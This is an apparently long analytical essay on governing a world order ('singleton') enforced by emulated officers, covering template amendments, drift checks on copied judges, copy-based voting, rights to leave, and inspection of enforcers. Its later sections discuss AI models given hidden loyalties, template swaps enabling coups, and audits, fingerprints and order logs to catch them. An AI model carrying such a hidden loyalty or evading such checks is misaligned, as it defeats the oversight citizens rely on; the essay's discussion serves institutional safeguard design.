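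The easiest remedy is to brief the officers. An officer loyal to the procedure will read about the repeal and obey it, so a briefing may be enough for a simple change. But the briefing grows every year. If each year's new law takes two hours to read, fifty years of it takes 100 hours, and an officer who works 40 hours between resets cannot finish it. Reading also does little to change habits she acquired by practice.

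The enforcement body eventually has to retrain a copy in the new law and save her in that state as the new template, or else pick a different person. Either way it has to test the result, and an amendment can fail unnoticed at this step. The examiners look for officers whose values have moved away from the template's, and the values of an officer who has accepted the amendment have moved. Suppose the amendment repeals the permit requirement for gatherings. In the old test, two hundred people gather without a permit and the correct response is to disperse them. The retrained copy fails because she lets them carry on.

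The protection against drift will reject the amendment unless somebody rewrites the marking criteria. The people who write the briefings, mark the tests and install the templates could each stop a law that 90 per cent of voters supported, just by carrying on as before.

The old template is also hard to get rid of. Forethought recommends keeping copies of everything important in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy it. After an amendment, parliament has to find every copy of the old template, because anyone who wants the old law back needs only one.

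Bostrom and Shulman suggest guarding against harmful changes to a digital mind by having an earlier saved state of the same mind watch the effects of a modification and then approve or veto it. They worry about self-protecting changes, such as when someone accepts a new loyalty that then removes any wish to go back. If a conspirator had made the new template devoted to the president, the old template might well notice.

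An earlier state of an emulated enforcer would judge even lawful amendments by the opinions held at the founding. A constable from 1900 might have vetoed a successor who arrested husbands for beating their wives. It would be safer to ask her only whether the change followed the procedure she swore to uphold, and to let her delay the new template but not block it.

Parliament could also make every template expire ninety days after an amendment that affects it. Obstruction would then leave the government with no police instead of the old police. I expect this would speed up the retraining, but it would also let the people who do the retraining threaten to leave the government without inspectors, and an order that exists to prevent plagues can hardly go without them for a month. Having several teams that could each produce the new template would weaken the veto more than any deadline.

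### A rule about weapons, fifty years on

Officers who want to obey the law still need someone to tell them what it means. Forethought's scheme of storing interpreters and starting them afresh for each dispute is harder to apply to a case than it sounds.

A founding rule might ban private bodies from keeping any weapon capable of killing more than a thousand people. Fifty years later, hospitals might treat emulated patients with a program that edits memories, for instance to remove the terror left by an accident. With small changes, the same program could erase every mind in a city's computers. Nobody at the founding had thought of such a program, so it is unclear whether the rule requires the hospitals to give it up.

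Officials start the judge from the state the founders saved fifty years ago, so nothing since then can have corrupted her. But she also knows nothing about those years, and she has to learn at least that the program has helped millions of patients, that it could be turned into a means of mass killing, and that a police unit once used it on prisoners. Any of these facts might change her values as well as her beliefs, and so might the order in which she hears them. Three facts can be ordered in six ways, so the officials start six copies and tell each one the facts in a different order. The copies can advise on how to brief further copies, and then they compare their conclusions.

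Forethought gives three grounds for suspecting that a judge has drifted and not merely learned. One is a ruling that plainly contradicts what the founders wrote. If they had written that the ban covers medical equipment and the judge exempted the hospitals anyway, any sensible listener would recognise the conflict. This sign is the most reliable but the least useful, because there is no need to wake the judge when the founders were that clear.

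As another check, officials give a less-informed copy of the judge a short, accurate summary of the verdict, such as "private hospitals may keep a program that could kill a million people". If she is confident that this breaks a rule she never wanted broken, the informed judge may have drifted. Forethought suggests using limited AI systems to search for accurate summaries that would provoke this reaction.

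The verdict might also depend on the order in which the judges are briefed, even if they think the order should not matter. For example, copies might call the program medicine if they hear about the patients first, but a weapon if they hear about mass killing first.

The summary test depends on an answer to the question it is supposed to settle. A summary that leaves out the judge's reasons will often sound shocking. A surgeon from 1800 who heard only that doctors now cut the hearts out of the dead and put them into strangers would probably conclude that medicine had gone mad. But a summary that includes the reasons makes the listener another informed judge. Somebody therefore has to decide how much of the reasoning an accurate summary contains, and that decision largely determines whether the verdict counts as drift.

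Agreement among the six copies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all have the same blind spots and all heard the same three facts. If an official had left out the police unit, they might have agreed just as firmly on a different answer. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that some copies have drifted or that the founders' purpose never covered a case like this. If the purpose didn't cover it, there is no faithful answer to find, and whether to ban the program or license it is a new decision. In a benign singleton, that decision belongs to the people it will affect.

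Forethought concedes that what counts as drift depends on the goal, and claims only that the procedure could greatly reduce arbitrariness. It also notes that human emulations are awkward to use because people have goals about themselves, and copies may each pursue their own happiness. For example, an emulated woman who wakes up after fifty years and learns that officials will switch her off after the hearing may struggle to concentrate on a question about hospital software.

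I think the scheme is most useful for the narrow historical question of whether the founders would have called this a weapon. It doesn't help decide whether anyone should still be bound by what they would have said.

### Stability without inquiry

When the copies keep disagreeing, a cautious institution can easily settle for a safe but second-rate option, such as taking the program away from the hospitals. It can also build simple AI systems that recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the judges in future.

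Forethought warns that an institution afraid of drift could refuse to look into philosophical ideas it didn't need and, with enough power, stop everyone else from doing so. Even values that would turn out to be incoherent on reflection could then survive indefinitely. In the extreme case, the institution would also halt technological development, because without new devices there would be no new disputes about what a weapon is. Civilisation might then be stuck on Earth when the planet becomes uninhabitable, but that is a very long way off. Forethought is especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because this would be compatible with complete stagnation.

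More speculatively, institutions that thought hard enough about ethics might end up acting in much the same way, whatever values they started with. If so, only institutions that refused to do that thinking could keep acting differently. Forethought doesn't claim that this is true, and hopes that few institutions would refuse.

In an order meant to be correctable, a ban on inquiry does damage earlier than a veto over templates does, because voters are unlikely to repeal a rule if nobody may discuss its flaws.

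Forethought's more attractive suggestion is an institution that could change only through a short list of approved routes, including elections and moral reflection. An election could alter the template, but a bribe or the shock of an attack could not. This seems to me close to what a benign singleton needs, though it uses much of the same machinery as a tyranny would, which is uncomfortable but probably unavoidable. The proposal leaves open what the officers should do when a majority votes for something that reflection condemns, and whether voters may remove voting from the list.

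### Binding the people who come later

Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to make permanent rules for the next. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he argued that the earth belongs to the living, that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one any longer is "an act of force" (quoted in Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, 2025). Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Thomas Jefferson* includes his comparison of two generations to two independent nations, neither of which can legislate for the other.

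The figure of 19 years came from death rates. More than half of the adults alive on a given day would be dead 19 years later, so the majority that had agreed to the constitution would be gone. The same reasoning gives strange results for emulations. A majority that doesn't age need never die, so its constitution need never expire. If deletion counts as death, the consent of officers on weekly resets would run out within days. It is also unclear whose years to count. For a mind that runs a hundred times faster than a brain, 19 calendar years are 1,900 years of experience, while 19 years of experience pass in about ten weeks.

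Madison replied that a constitution with an expiry date would bring a dangerous gap in government each time it lapsed. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would lose respect for laws that kept expiring. He preferred to infer consent from the absence of open dissent.

Madison's worry about gaps is stronger for a singleton, where a lapse of a few weeks in laboratory inspections could be fatal. Bostrom and Shulman add that if revolutions kept coming at their historical rate but on a digital timescale, no human could expect to live through them all. A society that ran a hundred times faster than ours and had one revolution for every fifty years of experience would have one every six months. But Madison's argument from silence is weaker for a singleton, because people say little when an officer may be listening.

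A singleton could hold regular votes on whether to revise its rules without setting a date for the rules to expire, provided that its officers would accept the results. New York, for example, asks its voters every twenty years whether to call a convention on the state constitution, and the existing constitution stays in force unless they approve a replacement.

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) discussed people who bind themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew lash him to the mast so that the Sirens' song could not lure him to his death. His *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) was much more sceptical about applying this idea to constitutions, since the people who write them are often binding somebody else. An officer who agrees to regular resets is binding herself, as Ulysses did, but the citizens born under the rules she enforces never agreed to them and can't count on anyone to lift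 them once the danger has passed.

Some constitutions contain clauses that no parliament may amend. Germany's Basic Law protects human dignity and democratic government this way. Yaniv Roznai, in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), explains such limits by treating the power to amend as delegated by the people. On this view, parliament may not use that power to destroy the constitution that grants it, but the people can still make a new one.

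This is a good answer as long as the army will eventually stand aside for the people. Copied officers who are loyal to the text would defend the clause against both parliament and the people. To avoid this, the founders would have to tell the officers in advance what counts as a new founding, perhaps a convention followed by two referendums. But that would give the clause an amendment procedure, though a difficult one. With officers like these, I think either people can change the clause by a route the officers recognise, or it lasts as long as the officers do.

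Permanent clauses protect mistakes as strongly as they protect rights. In 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress power to abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. Founders with better intentions would still make mistakes. If they wrote twenty permanent clauses and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all twenty were right would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

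Leaving every rule open to change is also dangerous, because a faction could win one election and use it to cancel the next. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, particularly ones that could accidentally remove the will to reverse them. This suggests entrenching little besides the means of correction. Elections, the freedom to criticise any rule, and the duty to update the templates after an amendment would be very hard to change. A majority could ban or allow the hospitals' program as many times as it wanted, but it could not cancel the next election.

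Minorities would need more protection than this, so some of their rights would have to go behind the same barrier, which would also protect any errors the founders made in defining those rights. Someone also has to decide who counts as a voter. If the founding text gave the vote only to people with biological bodies, those it excluded could never vote to correct the error. Giving a vote to every running copy would be very easy to exploit.

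### Voters who can copy themselves

Imagine 100 million citizens, one million of whom want to rewrite the constitution. The other 99 million are against it. If the million can copy themselves and every copy can vote, their share of the vote after *n* doublings is:

2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 99)

After six doublings they have 39 per cent of the votes. After seven they have 128 million votes against 99 million, or 56 per cent, and can win any ordinary election. After eight they have 72 per cent, enough to pass a two-thirds threshold.

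Constitutions usually protect their most important rules by requiring a larger majority, but copying makes this protection nearly worthless. The bloc reaches a 90 per cent threshold after ten doublings and a 99 per cent threshold after fourteen. If it doubles once a day, a clause that needs two-thirds of the vote takes it only one day longer to change than an ordinary law.

The copies would only need to exist long enough to vote. If voting took an hour, 127 million extra voters would cost $1.27 billion at Forethought's 2022 computing price of $10 an hour per brain. The hardware available in 2022 could have run at most a few million of them, but a world of emulations would have plenty.

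The other citizens could copy themselves in response. If they doubled every two days while the bloc doubled daily, they would hold out for about two weeks instead of one. If they kept pace exactly, the shares would stay the same but everyone would be poorer.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *ideas wanted democracy in an em world* described the same choice, arguing that giving every instance a vote would severely restrict legal copying, even though many people would want to make copies for ordinary reasons, while denying copies the vote would create a huge majority who have none.

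*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), an earlier paper by Shulman and Bostrom, has the fullest discussion of remedies. They propose asking whether we would accept a restriction on humans if humans had the same abilities as digital minds. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they would surely limit its use, so a limit on copying need not be prejudice against digital minds.

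Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies herself should share her vote with the copies. If a bloc of a million voters doubled seven times, each member would have 1/128 of a vote and the bloc would still have a million votes, so it would gain none by copying. But two copies who had spent forty years in different cities, with different friends and politics, would still have to split a vote, while their neighbour had one to herself. Shulman and Bostrom hold that how a mind came into existence does not by itself affect its moral status. They say elsewhere that equal status doesn't require equal treatment in every respect, but after forty years the reason for the smaller vote looks weak. If only surviving copies share the vote, the rule also gives each copy an incentive to delete others, because deleting half the group would double her own share.

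They also mention reproductive permits, which would limit numbers directly but let whoever issues them shape the electorate, and a bond that would pay for each new mind's needs. The bond would slow copying but let rich people buy votes. If it were a tenth of the average citizen's wealth, a bloc that owned a tenth of all wealth could afford 100 million copies and outvote everyone else. If it equalled the average citizen's wealth, the same bloc could afford only ten million copies, too few to win this way, but most citizens would find it very hard to pay for even one.

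In their later propositions, Bostrom and Shulman add that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin. This takes away the reward for illegal copying. It also punishes minds who had no say in how they came to exist, and a government could use it to weaken its opponents by finding fault with their licences.

A singleton could require two majorities for constitutional amendments, as Switzerland does with voters and cantons. One would be a majority of copies and the other a majority of lineages, with each scanned person's descendants sharing one vote. The bloc would win the first count after seven doublings but lose the second by 99 to 1 however long it kept copying itself. But a few small lineages could hold up a change that most living minds wanted. I would accept that for the rules about voting, though not for ordinary law.

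Shulman and Bostrom's boldest proposal is to outnumber any such bloc in advance with a supermajority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the agreed norms and would design their successors to want the same. The proposal is mainly meant to protect humans in a world where digital minds vastly outnumber them, and it might work for that purpose. They take seriously the objection that it is wrong to engineer minds to consent. They reply that a programmer creating a mind has no natural default to leave alone, and that a new mind might have no deeper wishes for the engineered ones to suppress. Neither reply carries over well to emulations, because a scanned person's existing mind is a natural default and already has wishes formed over a lifetime.

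A more basic problem is that the supermajority would not protect the power to amend. It would defeat the bloc of one million, but also every other attempt to change the norms, including those that deserved to succeed.

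## Whether people can leave

People who cannot change the rules they live under may still be able to escape them, and this possibility also protects those who stay. Bostrom points out that several things limit the damage when a single state goes bad. Better-run states may overtake it, and others may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Science and technology from elsewhere may reach it, and a more successful society may inspire reformers or revolutionaries. None of these checks would work against a bad singleton, because they all depend on somebody outside it.

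### Did foreign prosperity undermine communism?

Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, that communist officials lost faith because of richer neighbours. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and he thinks they saw that people abroad were richer and happier. Economic failure alone doesn't explain the reforms, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

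A regime can protect its officials' faith in the system by closing the border, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from abroad, and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no neighbours for its officials to envy or for it to fall behind.

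East Germany offers a partial test, because its people could watch their richer neighbour on television. More than 70 per cent did, by the regime's own surveys (Engelsberg Ideas, *How the GDR fell in love with the West*). The signal did not reach every region, so researchers can compare people with and without access. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) did this with formerly classified surveys and found that access to Western broadcasts made people more content with East German life and more favourable to their government. Kern later compared counties that had reception with similar ones that lacked it, and found no support for the common view that the broadcasts had helped the protests of 1989 to spread (The Monkey Cage, 2011).

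These results count against the idea that a glimpse of prosperity turns ordinary people against their rulers. They have little bearing on Caplan's officials, who saw the West in person and had the power to act on it. A stronger objection to his argument is that five communist regimes survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Dimitrov's *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* lists them as China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba, and emphasises how their institutions adapted. Caplan could reply that China did moderate after Mao, which is all his argument requires, but a ruling party can still learn from richer countries and stay in power.

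Caplan later gave an explanation that relies little on foreign examples. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, he argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, while stable regimes attract cautious and slightly squeamish careerists. In his account, Gorbachev did not realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have kept him in power, and he was too squeamish for that. This should worry anyone living under emulated enforcers, because a force that is repeatedly reset to its founding template never gets a second generation of careerists.

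In the 2008 chapter, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He would raise this to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one. Together these figures, which he admits are guesses, imply about a one-in-five chance of political unification (0.05/0.25 = 0.2). 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* rates the risk much lower because most long-lasting tyrannies would not be perpetual, but Caplan's estimate only requires them to last at least a thousand years.

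Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin as a democracy. He worried that it might later become totalitarian, with no free country left to act as a safety valve.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of leaving in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a failing organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to improve it (voice). One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though its customers could send their goods by truck. The customers who would have complained most were among the first to switch, so the railway lost its best critics.

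The same thing can happen to a country. More than a million Germans emigrated to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. *Exit and Voice*, a study of the consequences up to 1933, associates a one-standard-deviation increase in emigration between 1848 and 1854 with a Nazi vote share 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. Other causes could have intervened over those eighty years, but the study found no comparable effect for waves of economically motivated emigration.

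Exit can also strengthen voice. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) describes how mass flight and mass demonstrations combined to bring down East Germany, although people had earlier experienced them mainly as alternatives. Mueller's *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* argues that under authoritarian rule exit is often the only collective action open to ordinary people. A government may find it harder to explain the departure of professionals such as dentists than to ignore a petition.

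A singleton could permit some kinds of exit and forbid others. A woman might move from a strict religious town to a liberal city, with both under the same top agency. She might leave the agency's jurisdiction by joining an asteroid settlement that it had promised not to govern, though it could still send officers there. Or she might settle somewhere its officers could never physically reach.

### Why a singleton cannot let everyone go

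Leaving the singleton's reach would be the most complete protection against it, but it conflicts with what a singleton is:

1. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, including one from outside.
2. People who settle beyond its reach may become strong enough to threaten it.
3. It cannot prevent threats from people it cannot reach.
4. So if people are free to leave its reach, it will not remain a singleton.

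The first premise is part of Bostrom's definition. The second depends on how fast each side grows. If a colony starts with a billionth of the singleton's economy and doubles in size every ten years, it will take about 300 years to catch up with a singleton that has stopped growing, and it will never catch up with one that grows at the same rate. Caplan observes that a global tyranny might choose to stagnate, because avoiding all change is easier than avoiding only dangerous change. A tyranny that did so would be the most vulnerable to even a single shipload of emigrants.

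The third premise could fail if defence were so much easier than attack that no colony could harm anyone at home. The singleton would then be safe without controlling its emigrants, but it would no longer meet Bostrom's definition, because an independent power would still be within reach.

Settlers could also travel too far to ever return. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too distant to affect one another. The expansion of space will eventually separate most galaxies permanently, and Forethought cites a prediction that in about 150 billion years travellers will be able to reach only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. This is an exception to the second premise, but a dissident can't use it to leave.

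Forethought says that unauthorised space travel would probably be harmless to a dominant institution that already controls all the accessible resources in space. Emigrants could leave Earth whenever they wanted, but they would arrive somewhere the institution already owned.

### Letting settlers go on conditions

A singleton might let settlers leave if inspectors went with them. Shulman's joint teams could travel on the ship and watch for forbidden weapons. From ten light years away, a report would take ten years to reach home, and a response would take at least ten more. The inspectors would therefore need the power to stop a violation themselves, so part of the enforcement body would travel with the settlers.

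Bostrom suggests giving colonisers a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to any offspring. Checks on each new generation would become stricter as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. This could keep a civilisation together across vast distances, but colonists who could not want to break the singleton's laws would remain bound by them after leaving.

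It also isn't enough for the risk per colony to approach zero, because the number of colonies grows. Suppose the first colony has a 1 per cent chance of defecting. In each later generation the number of colonies doubles and the risk to each one halves:

2ᵏ × 0.01/2ᵏ = 0.01

To keep the total risk of defection low, safeguards have to improve faster than the colonies multiply. If the number of colonies doubles each generation and the risk per colony halves, the expected number of defections stays at 0.01 per generation. After thirty generations there would be about a billion colonies and a 26 per cent chance that at least one had defected. If better checks cut the risk per colony to a quarter each generation, that chance would stay below 2 per cent however many generations followed.

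A less intrusive condition would be to let the settlers govern themselves but search their ship for weapons before it left. This could work for a nearby settlement that inspectors could visit later. It would do little for a voyage to another star, because the settlers could use their knowledge to build weapons after they arrived. The ship itself would also be a weapon, because its crew could turn it round, and a vessel of 1,000 tonnes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has about as much kinetic energy as 100,000 one-megaton bombs.

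The remaining option is to let the singleton end when people disperse. A founding coalition might defend this as a natural limit on its power, since the singleton would keep the peace only while everyone lived close enough to destroy one another. But dispersal can't be undone, and Forethought counts it as a form of lock-in if independent groups send colonists in many directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible. The competition between minds that Bostrom wanted a singleton to restrain could then resume among the colonies.

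A benign singleton could put off deciding whether people can leave until its members understood the risks better. Bostrom mentions postponing wide-ranging colonisation until a singleton has the technology to ensure its own long-term stability. In a captured singleton, this would be a convenient excuse for keeping people in, because the rulers would decide when the technology was good enough. Voting at fixed intervals on whether people can leave would make it easier to tell a delay from a ban.

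The conditions a singleton sets on leaving its reach are better evidence of whether somebody has captured it than the lack of an unconditional right to leave, which no singleton can give everyone. Settlers who must travel with inspectors looking for a short list of weapons, but may otherwise live as they please, have most of what emigrants usually want. If the inspectors also collect taxes, censor the ship's library and choose the colony's governor, the settlers still live under the old order.

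### Moving between communities

Most people who wanted a different life would never board a starship, so they would benefit more from the freedom to move elsewhere inside the singleton.

Robert Nozick described a world built around the freedom to leave in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He began with a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a community and anyone in it can leave for another that she imagines. A community is stable only if none of its members would rather be in a different one. He thought the nearest real-world equivalent was a framework in which people could found, join and leave many kinds of community. Some might be monasteries or communes with rules that Nozick, a libertarian, would not have wanted a state to impose. The framework would forbid communities to conquer one another or hold members against their will.

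A singleton with a narrow mandate could provide such a framework. Bostrom's suggestion that a good singleton might deliberately keep up a variety of societies points in the same direction. It would restore some of the protections that a world of separate states provides, but mainly against a bad community:

| Protection in a world of states | Against a badly run community | Against a bad top agency |
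|---|---|---|
| Better-run rivals overtake it | Yes, if communities compete | No |
| Outsiders intervene | The top agency can | No |
| Residents emigrate | Yes, if another community admits them | No |
| New technology arrives from elsewhere | Yes | Only if the agency allows it |
| A better society serves as a model | Yes | Only if some community may live without the agency's rule |

Caplan notes that competing governments have to treat people well to keep their population and capital. If half the residents leave a badly run town, the town loses about half its tax base, but the singleton loses none of its own because those people still pay it taxes from wherever they move. Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it, and this remains true however many towns they can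 choose from.

Internal exit could even help a captured singleton. If its critics moved to a few tolerant towns, they would stop bothering officials elsewhere, and the officers would know where to find them. The founders could also show visitors the towns' different costumes, religions and school systems as proof of freedom, even though the same unaccountable police patrolled every town.

Variety among communities is more useful if it includes the singleton's own rules. Suppose all communities must limit copying, and half the population thinks the limit is too strict. The singleton could let a few communities, chosen by lot, try a looser limit for ten years while it monitored their computers for runaway growth. People would then have evidence about the limit and wouldn't have to rely on the singleton's claims. Testing a ban on engineered plagues this way wouldn't be safe, so the rules that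 most need outside comparison might never get it.

The number of communities also matters less than how different they are allowed to become. Caplan cites Orwell's *1984*, in which three equally miserable totalitarian states rule the world and none makes the others look bad. A singleton could have three thousand provinces and still be no better if it required them all to be run the same way.

### What makes a right to leave real

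People can leave only if another place will take them in. At the Évian Conference of 1938, 32 countries discussed Jewish refugees from Nazi Germany, and almost all declined to admit many more. In Nozick's framework too, each community may choose its own members, so an unpopular person could be free to leave a town but have nowhere to go. A singleton could address this by paying communities to accept newcomers, or by maintaining at least one decent place that must admit everyone.

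The emigrant also has to be able to afford the move. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants for their schooling, so leaving was legal but far too expensive for many who wanted to go. A community that owned all its members' homes and savings could have the same effect without a tax, because its members would have no money of their own to pay for the move.

People deciding whether to leave need to know what life is like elsewhere. Nozick saw that communities might keep this from their members, and that children raised in a closed community were an especially difficult case. Schools could be required to let outsiders visit, but a group that withdrew from the world for religious reasons might see these visits as the interference it fled. Evidence from East Germany also suggests that knowledge is not enough. Millions of people there watched Western television every evening,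 but most of them could not leave until 1989.

Finally, she must not have to leave a hostage behind. East Germany let pensioners visit the West from 1964, and it lost little if they stayed there because it no longer had to pay their pensions. When it allowed younger people to visit relatives, it often kept a spouse or child at home to make sure they came back. A right to leave may be worth very little if family members can use it only one at a time.

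### When a copy stays behind

An emulated citizen could meet some of these conditions more easily than a human emigrant could. Moving to another city would take a data connection and an available computer there. She could also send a copy to live there for a month and report back, although the copy might want to stay.

An emulated person who leaves her community can still be coerced through a copy of herself. If the community keeps a copy, it can threaten to run that copy in a prison unless she returns. It may not need the threat, because the copy has her skills and memories and can be put to work in her place. She has then escaped, but the copy, who remembers planning the same escape, is still in the community. An officer who retires to a distant colony while her template remains in service is in a similar position.

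Bostrom notes that emulations could reduce the risk of accidental death to a very low level by keeping backups in many places. But more backups also make it harder for an emulation to be sure that every copy of her has been deleted when she asks. If each of ten storage sites independently has a 5 per cent chance of secretly keeping a copy, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. She would do better to encrypt every backup, so that nobody who kept one could run it without the key. She could divide the key among five friends in different communities, so that any three of them could together restart her after an accident.

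Encryption protects an emulated person while she is stored, but in ordinary computing, whoever controls the machine she runs on can read her state from its memory and copy it without a key. They can pause her when she decides to leave, or restore her to a state saved before she thought of leaving. So she also needs control over her hardware, either by owning it or through a lease that forbids the host from stopping, copying or altering her without a court order.

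80,000 Hours raises the possibility that leaders could reset a simulated society to a point before they lost control. If a third of an emulated city's residents left in one week and crowds gathered to support them, the rulers could restore the city from the previous month's backup. East Germany's government had no comparable option when people fled and protested in 1989. The restored city would contain a copy of everyone who left, no resident would remember the crowds, and the rulers would know whom to watch. Those who had reached other hardware would still be free, but each would have a double in the city.

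Even an honest move between cities raises problems. If the old city deletes an emulated mind before the new city confirms her arrival, a failed transmission kills her. If it waits for confirmation, two copies of her exist for a moment, and a strict limit on copying would make every move a crime. The law would have to allow a short overlap and say what happens if the original no longer wants to be deleted once she sees that her copy has arrived safely.

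Some people will think that deletion is death even if a copy of them arrives elsewhere. In their view, transmission is not a way to leave, because the person who wanted to go dies and someone else arrives in the new city. They would have to travel switched off inside their own computers, and would depend on whoever carried them.

Finally, an emulated emigrant may not be able to tell whether she has left. Her old host could show her a convincing imitation of the new city, as the company in Bradley and Saad's example let Emma believe that she had escaped. A message from a real friend would reach her only through the host that was deceiving her. The friend is better placed to find out whether she has left, because the friend can go to the new city and look for her.

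## Who can check the enforcers

The host doesn't control the friend, so the friend can find out whether the emigrant has left. People who want to check a singleton's officers will rarely have help from someone the officers don't control. An inspector may live in a house the officers guard and work from records the officers keep, and whoever inspects the inspector will be in the same position.

### Hurwicz's circle of guards

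"Who will guard the guardians?" began as a jibe by the Roman poet Juvenal about husbands who set guards over their wives. Several centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The economist Hurwicz (2007) explained the regress behind Juvenal's question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* If nobody behaves well unwatched, every set of guards needs another to watch it, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

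Hurwicz thinks a finite number of guards can be enough. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so nobody goes unwatched. He adds that this works if watching a guard makes her honest, and most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

Let b be what a guard gains by stealing, p the chance that her watcher reports her, and F the penalty that follows a report. A guard who cares only about her own interests will stay honest if:

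p × F > b

The circle therefore needs guards who are independent of the ones they watch. If all three agree to split the treasure, p is zero, and if they are all copies of one template, the circle is close to one guard watching herself.

A circle of guards who watch each other also needs somebody who can impose the penalty. If there are three guards, and guard 1 steals while guard 2 looks away, guard 3 has nobody in the circle to report them to except the two thieves. A reward for reporting might prevent the conspiracy. If the treasure is worth 30 and each guard's share is 10, any reward above 10 makes telling the truth more profitable than taking a share, but someone outside the circle has to pay it.

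In Hurwicz's own examples, outsiders check the enforcers. Voters can dismiss supervisors who tolerate corrupt guards, which makes the voters the top-level guardians. In another example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation. Hurwicz thinks it reasonable to believe they acted from self-interest, since the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame.

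Both remedies are weaker under a singleton. Hurwicz assumes free voting, but the officers whom voters are supposed to control also guard the polling stations. The sting depended on ambition, but an officer on weekly resets has no career to advance. Resets also weaken individual punishment, so F may have to fall on her lineage, for example by retiring its template. That will deter officers only if they value their lineage's place in the force.

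Hurwicz also believes that there are "intervenors", people who would refuse to act corruptly even if they could get away with it and who have enough power or prestige to restrain others. Shulman's loyalty tests amount to a search for an intervenor who can be copied. If the search succeeds, the regress stops at the officers, but citizens then have to trust the people who ran the tests.

Hurwicz denies that Nash equilibria, arrangements in which nobody gains by changing only her own behaviour, are self-enforcing, because the usual argument counts only the moves that the rules allow. His objection would apply to a founding coalition that claimed its constitution enforces itself because each lineage does best by inspecting the others honestly as long as they do the same. If the constitution's designers had included faked inspections among the options, honest inspection might no longer have come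 out best.

### Template, software, orders and actions

An honest officer can carry out a corrupt order, or receive a lawful one through software that alters what she sees. Inspectors therefore have to check the template, the software that runs it, and the officers' orders and actions. No single group is well placed to check all of these.

Rival lineages could make the first check on a template. Forethought's coup report suggests taking a digital fingerprint of an AI model right after training and keeping it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the file, and in practice any change to the file changes the number. If several lineages fingerprinted the template in use each week and published their results, any citizen could compare them, and a mismatch would reveal that somebody had swapped the template.

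A matching fingerprint shows only that this is the mind the examiners approved. To judge its character, they need to question running copies and study how the template was made, including the original scan, the training and the candidates who failed. The coup report recommends that auditors of AI models have similar access to the training data, the code and its change history. Giving a mind a hidden loyalty may require very specific techniques, and auditors may find signs of these more easily in the records than in the finished mind.

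Governments or a rival lineage could check the software around the officers if they had their own engineers. Publishing the source code helps, but inspectors also need to know that the machines run what was published. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) that secretly added a back door to the login program. It also copied this behavior into any new compiler it built, so reading the source code of either program wouldn't reveal the back door. Inspectors would need to build the software themselves with different tools and compare the result with what is on the officers' machines.

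Courts and opposition parties are better suited to checking orders. They need a complete log of who gave each order and when. An order to photograph a building looks harmless until the log shows forty of them, each for a different newspaper office. The coup report recommends reviewing logs afterwards because some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions. A court could see a secret order at once, and the public could see it after the operation ended.

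Ordinary citizens are good at checking actions. A woman who sees officers take her neighbour away can report it without technical training. If the officers wear visible numbers and she is allowed to film them, she can ask a court for the order behind the visit. If the log contains no such order, either the officers acted without one or somebody removed it.

### Joint teams and the people outside them

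Shulman's joint inspection teams, in which each lineage in the ruling coalition watches the others, do well on most of these checks when the danger is one member cheating the rest, but much worse when the members collude.

| Object | If one member cheats | If all members collude |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Other lineages remain in the team | Outsiders have no right to examine any template |
| Software | Each side can check the open-source program | Outsiders can read the code but not inspect the machines |
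| Orders | Short public messages leave little room for secret instructions | The coalition decides what counts as a violation |
| Actions | Every member sees the same feeds and can raise the alarm | No member wants to raise it |

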